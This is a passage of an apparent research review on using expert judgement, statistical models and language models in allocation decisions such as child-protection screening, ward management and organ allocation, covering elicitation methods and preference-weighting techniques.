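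Karelaia and Hogarth combined five decades of this research, covering 78 papers, 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks.) On average, people's judgements correlated .55 with the truth, and models of the same people would have reached .64. The average $C$ was only .05, but it was .17 for experts and .03 for novices. It was also higher when people had to find or interpret the cues themselves (.13) than when an experimenter gave them the cues as numbers (.03). We would expect these differences if experts and people in realistic settings use information that the researchers' models left out.

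It was still not enough for the experts to match their models. With their average values in the equation ($G = .68$, $R_e = .74$, $R_s = .83$), they would need a $C$ of about .23 to break even. At .17, they score .48 and their models .50. Averages from dozens of different tasks can only give a rough answer, but the margin is small enough that a well-informed expert could easily outperform the model.

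These averages have other weaknesses. Four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory experiments, and where a paper reported no $C$, Karelaia and Hogarth often assumed it was zero. That was reasonable for artificial tasks but provides little evidence about wards. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* objects that earlier reviews did not properly correct for problems such as measurement error, which may have biased their conclusions about replacing judges. A correlation also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, although a triage officer makes a worse mistake by overlooking a dying patient than by rushing someone with bruises to hospital.

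There can be ethical and political reasons to prefer a formula, as well as accuracy. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a University of Oregon committee use a points system to divide fellowship cuts among departments. Someone told him that human judgement couldn't be systematised. Six months later the committee adopted such a system because its members had realised that they couldn't ethically or politically make the cuts by intuition.

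### When people know something the model doesn't

The best field evidence for keeping a person in the decision comes from child protection. Agencies in the United States can't investigate every call about possible abuse or neglect, so their workers have to decide which families get a visit. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its call workers a tool that turns administrative records about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. A software fault made it show the wrong score for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether the errors had misled the workers.

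For the most part they hadn't. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigators who visited the families seem to have agreed with them, accepting more than half of the underscored cases for services and only 15% of the rest. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the families the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, which only a supervisor could waive, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

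Some of the workers' advantage was information rather than tacit knowledge, because they could look up the correct records, which a working tool would also have had. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start the job with a score in front of them would do as well.

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) covers the same agency over a slightly longer period. If the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high-risk, it would have investigated 67.9% of the Black children and 50.0% of the white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% of the Black children and 43.1% of the white children, a gap of 7.1 points. The two gaps aren't fully comparable, because following the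 tool alone would have meant investigating many more children than the workers did, and perhaps more than the county had staff for.

It is unclear whether the workers were also more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. After the county supplied corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither result was reliable. They also doubted that the comparison was appropriate, because the tool predicts events, such as a child's removal from home, that the workers were not trying to predict.

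A randomised trial at a different agency gives firmer evidence. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers screen calls. For a random selection of families, the team could see a score predicting whether the child would be removed to foster care within two years. The score used the family's past records but not the current allegation, which the team heard read aloud.

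Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Yet the teams didn't investigate more families, or more high-scoring children. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate came to somewhat less harm than those not investigated in the control group, though the difference was only marginally significant. Nearly all the benefit was in complex cases, such as those where the team's notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams with the score didn't have to piece together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to what had changed.

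State law ruled out testing the score on its own, so Grimon and Mills simulated it. They assumed, in the score's favour, that children whom the workers had investigated but the score would have passed over would have been no worse off without a visit. Even with this assumption, the teams with the score did slightly better than the simulated score alone when the assumed benefit of a visit was realistic, though the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is strong evidence that the score helped the workers, but weaker evidence that the workers improved on the score.

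Experts' overrides can also be harmful. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Alex Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in detention after the scores were introduced. In both Kentucky and Allegheny County, people overrode a score because they thought their own judgement was better, and it took data on the results to tell which overrides improved the decision.

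A planner trained on past decisions also can't learn from cues that were never recorded. If a call worker sends an investigator because the caller sounded frightened, but the record contains only the family's history, her decision will look like noise. The agency can keep her or start recording what she hears, but it can't recover her skill from the old files.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

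Outcome data of this quality are rare, so it helps to have some idea in advance of whose intuition to trust. Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein, who had studied the fire officers, expected to disagree on this question but mostly agreed. In their view, an intuition is likely to be good if the environment is regular enough for its cues to predict what happens, and if the person has had enough opportunity to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. The person's confidence is not a reliable guide. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

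Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Infection has regular effects on a newborn's body, and the nurse soon learns from the blood test whether she was right. In a 1993 study by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter, nurses could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't explain how. The researchers identified the cues by asking about particular babies. Some of the cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

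Kahneman's own early work is a good contrast. In the 1950s he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no validity, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Although he had feedback, he had no cues that predicted how candidates would perform.

Ward management probably comes closer to meeting the conditions than the other main kinds of allocation. Monday's caesareans fill beds on Thursday every week, and a charge nurse who misjudges the workload finds out before the shift ends. But she never sees how the assignment she rejected would have worked, and she may learn little about slower effects, such as a colleague's exhaustion building up over months.

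In organ allocation, the quality of feedback varies. A transplant surgeon learns within days or weeks whether a kidney works, but has to wait years to learn how long it lasts. If she turns a kidney down and it goes to a patient at another hospital, she may never hear what became of it. National registries follow thousands of recipients for years, so a formula can be based on much better feedback about long-term survival than any surgeon gets. Her judgement of a particular patient's frailty may still be a useful input to the formula.

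In mass-casualty triage, the cues are reasonably regular because bleeding and blocked airways affect bodies in predictable ways, and emergency staff see them every day. But staff rarely practise rationing. Few people handle more than one or two events in which they must leave a treatable patient waiting, and ambulances take the casualties away before anyone knows how the patients fared. Triage experts also disagree, so they can't all have learned the same lesson from experience. There is a good case for copying how they assess injuries, but a much weaker one for copying how they decide whom to pass over.

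Feedback can also be misleading, particularly when the decision itself affects the outcome. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who thinks certain customers tip badly, serves them carelessly, and gets the small tip he expected. A doctor who refuses an intensive-care bed to a patient she thinks is unlikely to survive may feel vindicated when the patient dies, although the bed might have saved him. Even accurate feedback may teach less than expected. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people only the outcomes improved their judgement, but telling them how the cues relate to the outcome did help. A hospital that wants its charge nurses' intuitions to be worth copying might therefore show them which signs have predicted trouble on their ward.

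Disaster relief as a whole looks like the least promising case for copying expert judgement, though parts of the job are much more regular. Earthquakes and floods differ in terrain, politics and road damage, and a coordinator may see only a few large ones in her career. When deaths fall after aid arrives, it is hard to know how much of the fall is due to the aid. She may still have an excellent sense of how long it takes to unload a plane at a damaged airfield, even if she can do little more than guess which district will need its cargo in ten days.

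## Getting experts' reasons into words

Suppose a charge nurse on a labour ward postpones an induction although the whiteboard shows a free room and a free nurse. When a colleague asks why, she says the floor felt busy, an answer no programmer could turn into a constraint. Researchers have been looking for ways to get better answers since the days of expert systems. Most of their methods ask about particular cases instead of general rules, as the interviews with neonatal nurses did.

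### Questions about a single decision

The critical decision method developed out of the interviews with fire officers that led Klein to recognition-primed decisions. The interviewer first asks for an incident in which the expert's own judgement made a difference. The charge nurse picks that Tuesday and tells the story without interruption. The interviewer then retells it, and together they put the events on a timeline, which tends to bring back things the first telling left out. The nurse now remembers walking through triage at twenty to two and noticing that a woman having her third baby had stopped chatting between contractions.

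Next the interviewer asks, for each decision point, what the nurse saw and heard, what she expected to happen, what else she could have done, and whether the situation reminded her of an earlier one. She says she expected the woman in triage to need a room within the hour. The whiteboard didn't show this, or that the free nurse had qualified in the spring and had never handled a fast delivery alone.

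The interviewer finishes with "what if" questions. These may be the most valuable questions for anyone building a planner, because they can separate the expert's estimates from the weight she gives to different considerations. Suppose the nurse had been certain that the woman in triage wouldn't deliver before evening. If she would then have gone ahead with the induction, her decision rested on an estimate of demand. Suppose instead that the woman waiting for the induction had already had one postponement that week. If that would have changed the nurse's mind, she also gives some weight to fairness.

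All of these answers depend on memory or imagination. A nurse who knows that the baby arrived at half past two may remember being more certain than she was at the time. Her answer to a "what if" question is a prediction of what she would do, and it could be wrong.

Thinking aloud avoids the problem of memory. The nurse runs a simulated ward, like the one the Boston researchers used, and says whatever passes through her mind as she works. If she falls silent, the researcher only asks her to keep talking. The transcript might read, "Room four's free, so is the new nurse, third baby in triage, leave the induction." It preserves the order in which she looked at things, which she would probably have forgotten a week later. The researcher saves any questions about why for the end, following Ericsson and Simon. The method records little when a nurse recognises a situation at a glance, and she can't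 narrate a real shift in front of her patients.

### Which two are alike?

The psychologist George Kelly devised the repertory grid in the 1950s to find out which distinctions a person uses to make sense of the world. An interviewer using one would give the charge nurse three past shifts, each with an induction booked, and ask which two were alike and how the third differed. She might say that Tuesday and Sunday could have gone off at any minute, while Friday was steady. The interviewer turns this contrast into a scale from 1 to 5, and she rates every shift on it. Another set of three brings out another contrast. After a few rounds, the grid might look like this:

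| Shift | Steady (1) to could go off any minute (5) | Staff need me there (1) to I can leave them alone (5) | Empty board (1) to full board (5) | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 5 | 2 | 3 | Postponed |
| Friday | 1 | 2 | 5 | Went ahead |
| Sunday | 4 | 1 | 2 | Postponed |
| Monday | 5 | 5 | 3 | Went ahead |

How full the board was doesn't explain her decisions. She went ahead on Friday, when it was full, and postponed on Sunday, when it was nearly empty. Monday and Tuesday were equally volatile and equally full, but on Monday she had staff she could leave alone. She seems to postpone when the ward is volatile and the staff also need her. Four shifts are too few to establish this, but the interviewer can check it against the next twenty.

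A computer still can't look up "could go off any minute", so interviewers often add laddering. They ask "how can you tell?" to get down to observable cues and "why does that matter?" to get up to goals. The first question might lead back to the woman who stopped chatting.

Li and Zhao name Kelly's grid as a forerunner of their proposal for collecting exceptions to rules. They look for two cases that differ in only one relevant variable, one where a rule worked and one where it failed, such as a Monday and a Tuesday that differ only in staffing. If two variables changed, they would split the comparison and look for more cases.

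### How much the interviews recover

Richard Clark and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked trauma surgeons to explain how to insert a shunt into the femoral artery. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. A structured interview with one surgeon produced a fuller and more accurate description than several surgeons gave from memory.

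Only ten surgeons took part, so the exact percentage shouldn't carry much weight. Surgeons may also leave out a step because it seems too obvious to mention, so an omission doesn't prove they couldn't describe it. Counting omissions requires a complete list of steps, which surgeons can agree on for a standard procedure but nobody has for running a ward.

Researchers have not agreed on a best method for eliciting expert knowledge. In *Eliciting Expert Knowledge to Inform Training Design*, Clewley, Dodd and colleagues searched for research from 2013 to 2018 on eliciting expertise in complex and dangerous work, and narrowed 2,489 results to 20 papers. The critical decision method appeared in four, all by the same two researchers. Clewley and colleagues concluded that no single method captures every important step, and complained that researchers who combined methods rarely explained why.

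Their own plan, designed for training bomb-disposal operators, starts with the written procedures and the relevant theory. Experts then compare past incidents in a repertory grid, go through one of them in a critical-decision interview, and finally think aloud in a simulation while researchers ask "what if" questions. The order makes sense because each stage can test what the previous one found. The "what if" questions are more doubtful, since answering them during the simulation may change what the operator pays attention to. The plan had not yet been tested when the paper was written.

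### When experts would rather not say

An expert who can explain a decision may have good reasons not to, especially if the people asking are building a system to replace her. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran), the field study closest to allocation, followed AI developers at a fashion company for four years. One project involved ten allocators who divided about 5,000 products a week among some 180 shops. Their software forecast each shop's sales, but they often overrode it. When a developer asked one allocator how he decided when to override it, he said, "It's hard to explain. It's a feeling."

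Earlier research suggested that people in this position would hold back for fear of losing their jobs. The allocators instead asked how the project was going and suggested what the tool should do. Narayanan and colleagues think they cooperated because allocation was the core of their work, so they wanted a good tool. Their manager had also told them to take part, which probably helped.

The developers never put the feeling into words, but they did learn that the allocators all distrusted the forecasts, so they built a neural network that forecast sales better. The company considered the network a great success, and by the end of 2023 it employed about half as many allocators as before. One allocator had said during the interviews that the company wouldn't need them if it had perfect forecasts. Workers elsewhere who hear about this may be less forthcoming in interviews.

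The same developers failed with a tool for scheduling shop staff, mainly because managers disagreed about what it should achieve. Secrecy and tacit knowledge mattered less. Finance managers wanted payroll to stay within a set share of sales, district managers wanted staffing to follow customer traffic, and store managers wanted to give their senior people a full 40 hours to keep up morale. Each group could explain what it wanted, but interviews could not have uncovered a shared objective because none existed. One store manager admitted to adjusting numbers in the official planning spreadsheet until the right percentage came out. The developers eventually adopted the finance managers' objective, largely because finance had been the most helpful, and a trial in 20 shops found no effect.

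Experiments give clearer evidence of withholding. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) surveyed 1,039 full-time workers in the United States. In areas such as dealing with clients and managing projects, more than 80% said they had knowledge that their employer hadn't recorded. Everyone then watched a two-minute video about AI at work. A randomly chosen group saw a version explaining that companies can train these systems on recordings of employees' work. That group scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share knowledge, for example by documenting their work or demonstrating it on camera. They were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference was not statistically significant.

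These were only stated intentions. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises a later version of the study, in which researchers offered 971 people $10 for the survey data they had already provided. Of those who had seen the video about training data, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others.

Cullen and colleagues argue that it is rational for workers to withhold what they know, because whatever a worker reveals this year improves the system her employer could fall back on if they can't agree on her pay next year. Most of the informed workers wanted the right to sell their own data. That right would remove their reason to withhold it but might not leave them better off, because if ten allocators know much the same things and nine have sold their data, the tenth has almost nothing new to sell. In the researchers' model, both the workers and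 the firm gain if the workers own the data jointly and bargain as a group.

Workers seem more willing to share what they know with other people than with AI. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals work through a realistic problem from their own field, such as an employee's private complaint about a manager. The researchers then asked whether an organisation could reuse the results. When the users would be other professionals, 30 of 31 agreed, and when the users would be AI systems, 23 of 30 still agreed.

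Mistakes are harder to share than successes. Li and Zhao acknowledge that people are less candid when their failures go into a lasting record under their names. The charge nurse might happily explain an induction she was right to postpone but never mention one she should have postponed and didn't.

Experts might share more of their knowledge if they get credit for it. Cullen's *Creating AI Coworkers* is a registered trial at a large consulting firm where employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge. A randomly chosen half of the employees receive recognition and promotion opportunities for the agents they create. The trial runs until July 2027.

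### Reasons inferred from what experts did

When experts are willing to explain their work but can't, researchers can study what they do. The La Nación newspaper column *El desafío de aprender de la experiencia humana* describes how a Dutch company that builds bricklaying robots interviewed bricklayers, who said little more than that they had always done it that way. Hours of video showed that the bricklayers vibrated their hands slightly as they pressed each brick down, which works mortar into the brick's pores. The company's robots now make the same movement.

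Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried something similar with maths tutoring. Their data were 700 real exchanges between tutors and children in the first five grades, each ending with a mistake by the child. In one, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child says Mike has ten left. The original tutor, a novice, called it a good try and awarded a point for responding. An expert who read the exchange suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike ate.

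Wang and colleagues had earlier collected the exchanges and interviewed four expert tutors about how they respond to mistakes. They produced a guide with three steps, each with a menu of options: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Cho and colleagues used this guide to represent what experts can say about their own thinking.

The researchers had the language model GPT-4o write a rival guide. They gave it 320 of the exchanges, with the novice's and the expert's replies, and asked it to extract how the experts think. GPT-4o wrote eight steps, including acknowledging the child's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. It also wrote two other guides, one without seeing any exchanges and one from the exchanges but with only three steps, to match the number in the experts' guide.

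They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave each group one guide or none, and had everyone reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The last column shows how far the novices' average fell short of the experts':

| Guide | Novices | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, without exchanges | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, from exchanges, three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
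| Experts' own | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, from exchanges, any number of steps | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices with the eight-step guide scored about as well as the experts and 0.52 points higher than novices with the experts' own guide, a statistically significant difference. Novices with the experts' guide scored no better than those with the guide GPT-4o wrote from general knowledge.

In a parallel test, GPT-4o wrote the replies, and the researchers added a score for sounding human. The eight-step type of guide again beat the experts' guide, by 0.25 points. The model's replies also outscored the experts' own by 0.68 points. Guides based on one to three exchanges gave unstable results near or below the experts' level, while guides based on many more did consistently better.

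Cho and colleagues conclude that experts know more than they can tell and that a model can help put some of that knowledge into words. But nearly all of the novices' advantage with the model's eight-step guide came from caring, where they scored 0.82 points higher than with the experts' guide. Usefulness showed no significant difference. The model's guide has tutors begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the novices who used it opened with something like "Good try". The experts' guide includes encouragement only as one option in a long list. It may have done worse partly because it reads like a scheme for classifying replies, whereas the model's guide gives instructions that a beginner can follow straight away.

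When GPT-4o wrote the replies, two sets of general tutoring tips from university websites scored about as high overall as the guide drawn from the exchanges. But the guide's replies scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher for usefulness than those from the two sets of tips, so the guide probably contained something specific to teaching maths.

Another weakness is that GPT-4o scored the effects of guides it had written. The main results held up when Grok 4 Fast did the scoring, and the tests on model-written replies also held up when two newer Claude models did every step. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the inferred guides were no better than no guide. Eight experienced tutors ranked a sample of replies in much the same order as GPT-4o overall (a correlation of .71), but agreed with it less about usefulness (.54) than about caring (.79). Nobody measured whether children learned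 more.

Tutoring also suits this method better than most allocation does, because the text the model read contained everything the expert tutor saw. But the charge nurse's decision depended on the fact that a woman in triage had gone quiet, and nobody recorded her silence.

### Forty templates for a diversion programme

Programmes that offer offenders supervision and support instead of prison have limited places. Case managers often infer things about applicants that the file doesn't record, such as how much support they have at home. In *Latent Feature Mining for Predictive Model Enhancement with Large Language Models*, Li, Shi and Ward (2024) describe FLAME, their attempt to teach a language model to make the same kind of inference.

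In their first test, the researchers hid each person's recorded risk level and had the system infer it. They turned each record into a short written profile with help from GPT-4. They then wrote 40 sample explanations linking profiles to risk levels, drawing on expert input, an established risk-scoring formula and the programme's code book. A language model used these as templates to generate 3,000 more. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the explanations and tested both on people who weren't in the training data.

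Chicago Booth's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines* reports the accuracy as about 75%, compared with 45–60% for traditional machine-learning models. The difference was largest for the highest-risk group, which had only 371 training examples. On the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached 81% for this group, compared with 38% for Llama 2 and about 20% or less for the traditional models.

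The comparison favours FLAME in one respect, because the people writing its templates had the code book for the official scoring procedure that produced the recorded risk levels, while the traditional models had only the data. FLAME may therefore have learned the official procedure better than the traditional models did, without learning much of what case managers know beyond it. Accuracy was also measured against the recorded risk level, not against whether the person went on to reoffend.

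The other tests come closer to unstated judgement. Li and colleagues had the system infer what support each person would need, which the files didn't record, and adding this improved predictions of who would complete the programme. They also used the method on hospital records to infer how much support patients would have after discharge. With this information, traditional models predicted where patients would go 71–76% of the time, up from 63–65%. Hospitals can plan their beds better when they know which patients are likely to need a care home.

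The inferences can still be unfair or false even when they improve prediction. In the researchers' example, being single, having a drug problem and living in a high-crime area count as signs that someone lacks social support. An experienced case manager might make the same inference and be wrong about the particular person. The researchers present the method partly as a way around ethical limits on collecting sensitive information, but inferring someone's circumstances can be as intrusive as asking about them, and the person gets no chance to correct the inference.

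### Models that ask the questions

A language model can also interview the expert, which would make the old methods far cheaper. Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas introduced an early version, generative active task elicitation, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 asked people about topics such as which articles they would like to read and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. It could ask open questions or yes-or-no questions, or invent a borderline case for the person to judge. A model then used the transcript to predict the person's answers to new cases.

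These interview transcripts were generally more informative than instructions people wrote themselves or examples they labelled. Participants said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. Raising new considerations may be useful, but if preferences form on the spot, it may also help create the answer the interviewer records. The participants were members of the public describing their own preferences, with no special expertise to recover.

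Zuin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent that questions a firm's employees to reconstruct knowledge scattered among them. It achieved recall of about 95% across 864 simulations. Because the employees were simulated, the test shows that the agent can find who knows something and combine their answers, but not whether it can help a real person explain something she has never put into words.

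Song and colleagues' study of sharing used real professionals. After each participant solved the problem and wrote down their reasoning, two simulated coworkers asked what to do in such a situation and why. A language model then sorted the answers into facts, procedures and conditions for using them, and the participant could correct the list. Asking as a coworker is sensible because people explain things to colleagues every day. But the coworkers asked for reasons directly, which Ericsson and Simon warned against. A model could instead follow the critical decision method, building a timeline and asking about cues before asking "what if" questions. None of these studies compared a model with a skilled human interviewer.

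### Whose reason is it?

An explanation can sound right, predict an expert's decisions and help a beginner make similar ones without being the expert's actual reason. Nisbett and Wilson found that people's explanations of their own judgements were often no more accurate than a stranger's guess. Language models are trained on vast numbers of plausible explanations, so they are especially good at producing such guesses.

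FLAME shows how easily this can happen. When Li and colleagues generated their 3,000 training explanations, they gave the model each person's correct risk level along with the profile, so the model was explaining an answer it already had. The automatic checks confirmed that the explanations mentioned important details such as age and employment, but not that a case manager would have reasoned that way. The researchers were still hiring people to check the model's reasoning when they published.

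If the eight-step guide helps novice tutors, it doesn't matter to them whether the experts actually thought in eight steps. But when a hospital has to tell a patient why she lost her place in the queue, she is entitled to the real reason.

High accuracy can hide a wrong explanation. Suppose the charge nurse postpones inductions only when the ward is volatile and the staff are inexperienced, but a model's explanation, based on a year of records, is that she does it after busy mornings. If the two explanations agree on 95 shifts out of 100, the wrong one will still predict her decision 95% of the time. Only her decisions on the other five shifts can show which is right. Even a model that closes the whole articulability gap could have the wrong explanation.

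Researchers can simulate more shifts of that kind. They might keep the busy morning, replace the new nurse with an experienced one, and see whether the induction goes ahead. If it does, the busy morning can't be the whole explanation, regardless of the model's output or the nurse's account.

Asking the nurse to approve the model's explanation is a weaker test. Song and colleagues' participants made few changes to the summaries of their own knowledge, which could mean the summaries were accurate or that people readily accept a sensible account of themselves. Mixing in decoys, such as explanations the model wrote for another nurse's decisions, would help distinguish the two. If she accepts the decoys as readily as the explanations of her own decisions, her approval is weak evidence that the model has correctly explained why she postponed the induction.

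## Inferring values from experts' choices between cases

A surgeon who can't explain how much a year on the waiting list should count may still find it easy to say which of two patients should get a kidney. Researchers can ask her many such questions, called pairwise comparisons, and infer from her choices how much weight she gives each factor, without asking for her reasons.

Invented cases also avoid the problem of the two doctors who gave the same patient an intensive-care bed for different reasons, because the researcher supplies the estimates. If the description says that a patient will gain 20 years of life, surgeons who all believe it but choose differently probably disagree about what matters.

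### From choices to weights

Suppose the surgeon cares about the years of life $L$ that a patient would gain and the years $T$ that the patient has waited. Her score for a patient is then:

$$u = w_L L + w_T T$$

People don't pick the higher score every time, so the researcher assumes that a random error affects each score before the surgeon compares them. If the errors follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, the probability that she prefers patient A to patient B is:

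$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

This is the logistic choice model. Suppose her weights are 0.1 for each life-year gained and 0.2 for each year waited. Patient A would gain 20 years and has waited 3, for a score of 2.6. Patient B would gain 10 and has waited 7, for a score of 2.4. The difference of 0.2 gives a probability of .55 that she chooses A. If B had waited only one year, the probability would be .80.

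The researcher sees the surgeon's choices but has to infer the weights behind them. A computer tries different weights and keeps the ones that make those choices most probable.

Only the ratio of the weights describes her values, and here it means that a year of waiting counts as much as two years of life. The size of the weights shows how consistently she applies those values. If both weights were ten times larger, the ratio would be the same, but she would choose A 88% of the time. A researcher who compares two surgeons' raw weights may think that one surgeon cares more about everything, when she is only more consistent.

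The model also assumes that every year of waiting counts the same. Suppose the surgeon actually follows a rule that nobody waits beyond five years. If only one of the two patients has waited longer than that, this patient gets the kidney. Otherwise it goes to whoever would gain more life. She applies the rule without a single slip, and makes these two choices:

| Gets the kidney | Doesn't get it |
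|---|---|
| Gains 10 years, has waited 6 | Gains 20 years, has waited 4 |
| Gains 14 years, has waited 1 | Gains 10 years, has waited 4 |

A weighted sum produces the first choice only if a year of waiting is worth more than 5 life-years, and the second only if it is worth less than about 1.3, so no set of weights can produce both. The fitted weights will fall somewhere in between and the model will treat the misfit as error, which makes a surgeon who never breaks her rule look erratic. She would make both choices every time, but with the weights of 0.1 and 0.2 the model gives them probabilities of .35 and .45, because it spreads the jump at five years evenly over all the years.

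Adding a yes-or-no term for "has waited more than five years" would fix this, but the researcher has to think of it first. Thresholds seem to be common. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Ten of them used a threshold or otherwise counted some feature unevenly.

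### Choosing the next question

Experts have little time for surveys, so it helps to ask only informative questions. Active elicitation uses the answers so far to choose the next question.

Suppose the surgeon's choices imply that a year of waiting is worth between one and three life-years. We would learn nothing by asking her to choose between a patient who would gain 10 more years of life and one who has waited 2 years longer, because she would pick the first at any value in that range. A better question is whether she would choose a patient who would gain 8 more years of life or one who has waited 4 years longer. She will pick the second only if a year of waiting is worth more than two life-years, so either answer halves the range. If she never made an error, ten such questions would narrow it about a thousandfold.

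Because she does make errors, the program can't simply discard half the range. It keeps a probability for every possible set of weights $w$ and updates these after each answer. A common approach is to ask the question that maximises:

$$I = H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p_w]\big) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p_w)\big]$$

Here $p_w$ is the probability that someone with weights $w$ would pick the first patient, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the probability is .5. The first term is large when the program can't predict the answer. The second is small when the surgeon would answer firmly, whatever her weights are. A case in which she could as easily pick either patient is therefore a poor question, even though nobody could predict her answer.

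Johnston and colleagues built a system of this kind for rationing care during the Covid-19 pandemic, and had members of the public compare whole policies instead of patients. The approach has two weaknesses. As the range narrows, the remaining questions are between options that are nearly equal, and people answer those least consistently. The program can also detect only the kinds of rules its model allows, so one built on a weighted sum may never ask the questions that would reveal a five-year rule.

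### Aid deliveries and kidney exchanges

In one of the few studies of this kind with real allocation experts, *Assessing Trade-offs among Multiple Objectives for Humanitarian Aid Delivery Using Expert Preferences* (Gralla, Goentzel and Fine, 2014), 18 experienced humanitarian logisticians judged alternative plans for delivering disaster aid. The plans differed in the amount of cargo delivered, its speed and cost, and which goods and places were prioritised. The logisticians cared most about the amount of cargo and least about cost, and they favoured vulnerable communities and critical goods. An optimiser can use weights inferred from such judgements directly in its objective. But how much cost appears to matter depends partly on how widely costs differed between the plans, and a sample of 18 is too small to represent the whole profession.

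Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, gave the public's judgements a more limited role. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with each other. An algorithm finds the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. The researchers asked people online to choose between patients who differed in age, drinking and general health, then used scores fitted to those choices to break the ties. In simulations, this did not reduce the number of transplants, but the kinds of patients people favoured received kidneys more often.

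Specialists might not want to supply such scores. Keswani and colleagues cite research by Tong and colleagues in which kidney doctors prioritized patients' health and preferred to leave the social questions to policymakers.

### Setting the weights for donor lungs

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for matching donor organs with patients. Its old lung rules had hard boundaries. For example, a patient 248 nautical miles from the donor would get an offer before a higher-priority patient at 252 (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022, *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*). The network decided to replace such rules with a single score for each patient, a plan it calls continuous distribution, and it needed weights for the factors in the score.

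It collected opinions with the analytic hierarchy process, a method associated with the mathematician Thomas Saaty. Participants usually compare considerations instead of cases, and rate how much more one matters than another on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). Suppose someone rates urgency 3 against survival after the transplant, survival 2 against ease of placement, and urgency 6 against ease of placement. These answers are consistent and give weights in the ratio 6:2:1, or 67%, 22% and 11%. If the last rating had been 3, the answers would conflict, and the method would look for the weights that best fit all three.

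*Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports 196 people's responses to a lung prioritization exercise. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44% of them, and 31% were patients, a group that included relatives and donors. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise. The network's lung committee, mostly specialists, completed it separately. A research firm also used records of past matches to estimate the old policy's implied weights. The table compares some of these results, in percentages, with the committee's final answers from OPTN (2021) and the scores the network later used, from HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*.

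| | Old policy | Community | Committee, final | Score from 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 18 | 29 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 13 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Hard to match | 5 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 | 4 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Has donated an organ | – | 11 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Ease of placement | 81 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

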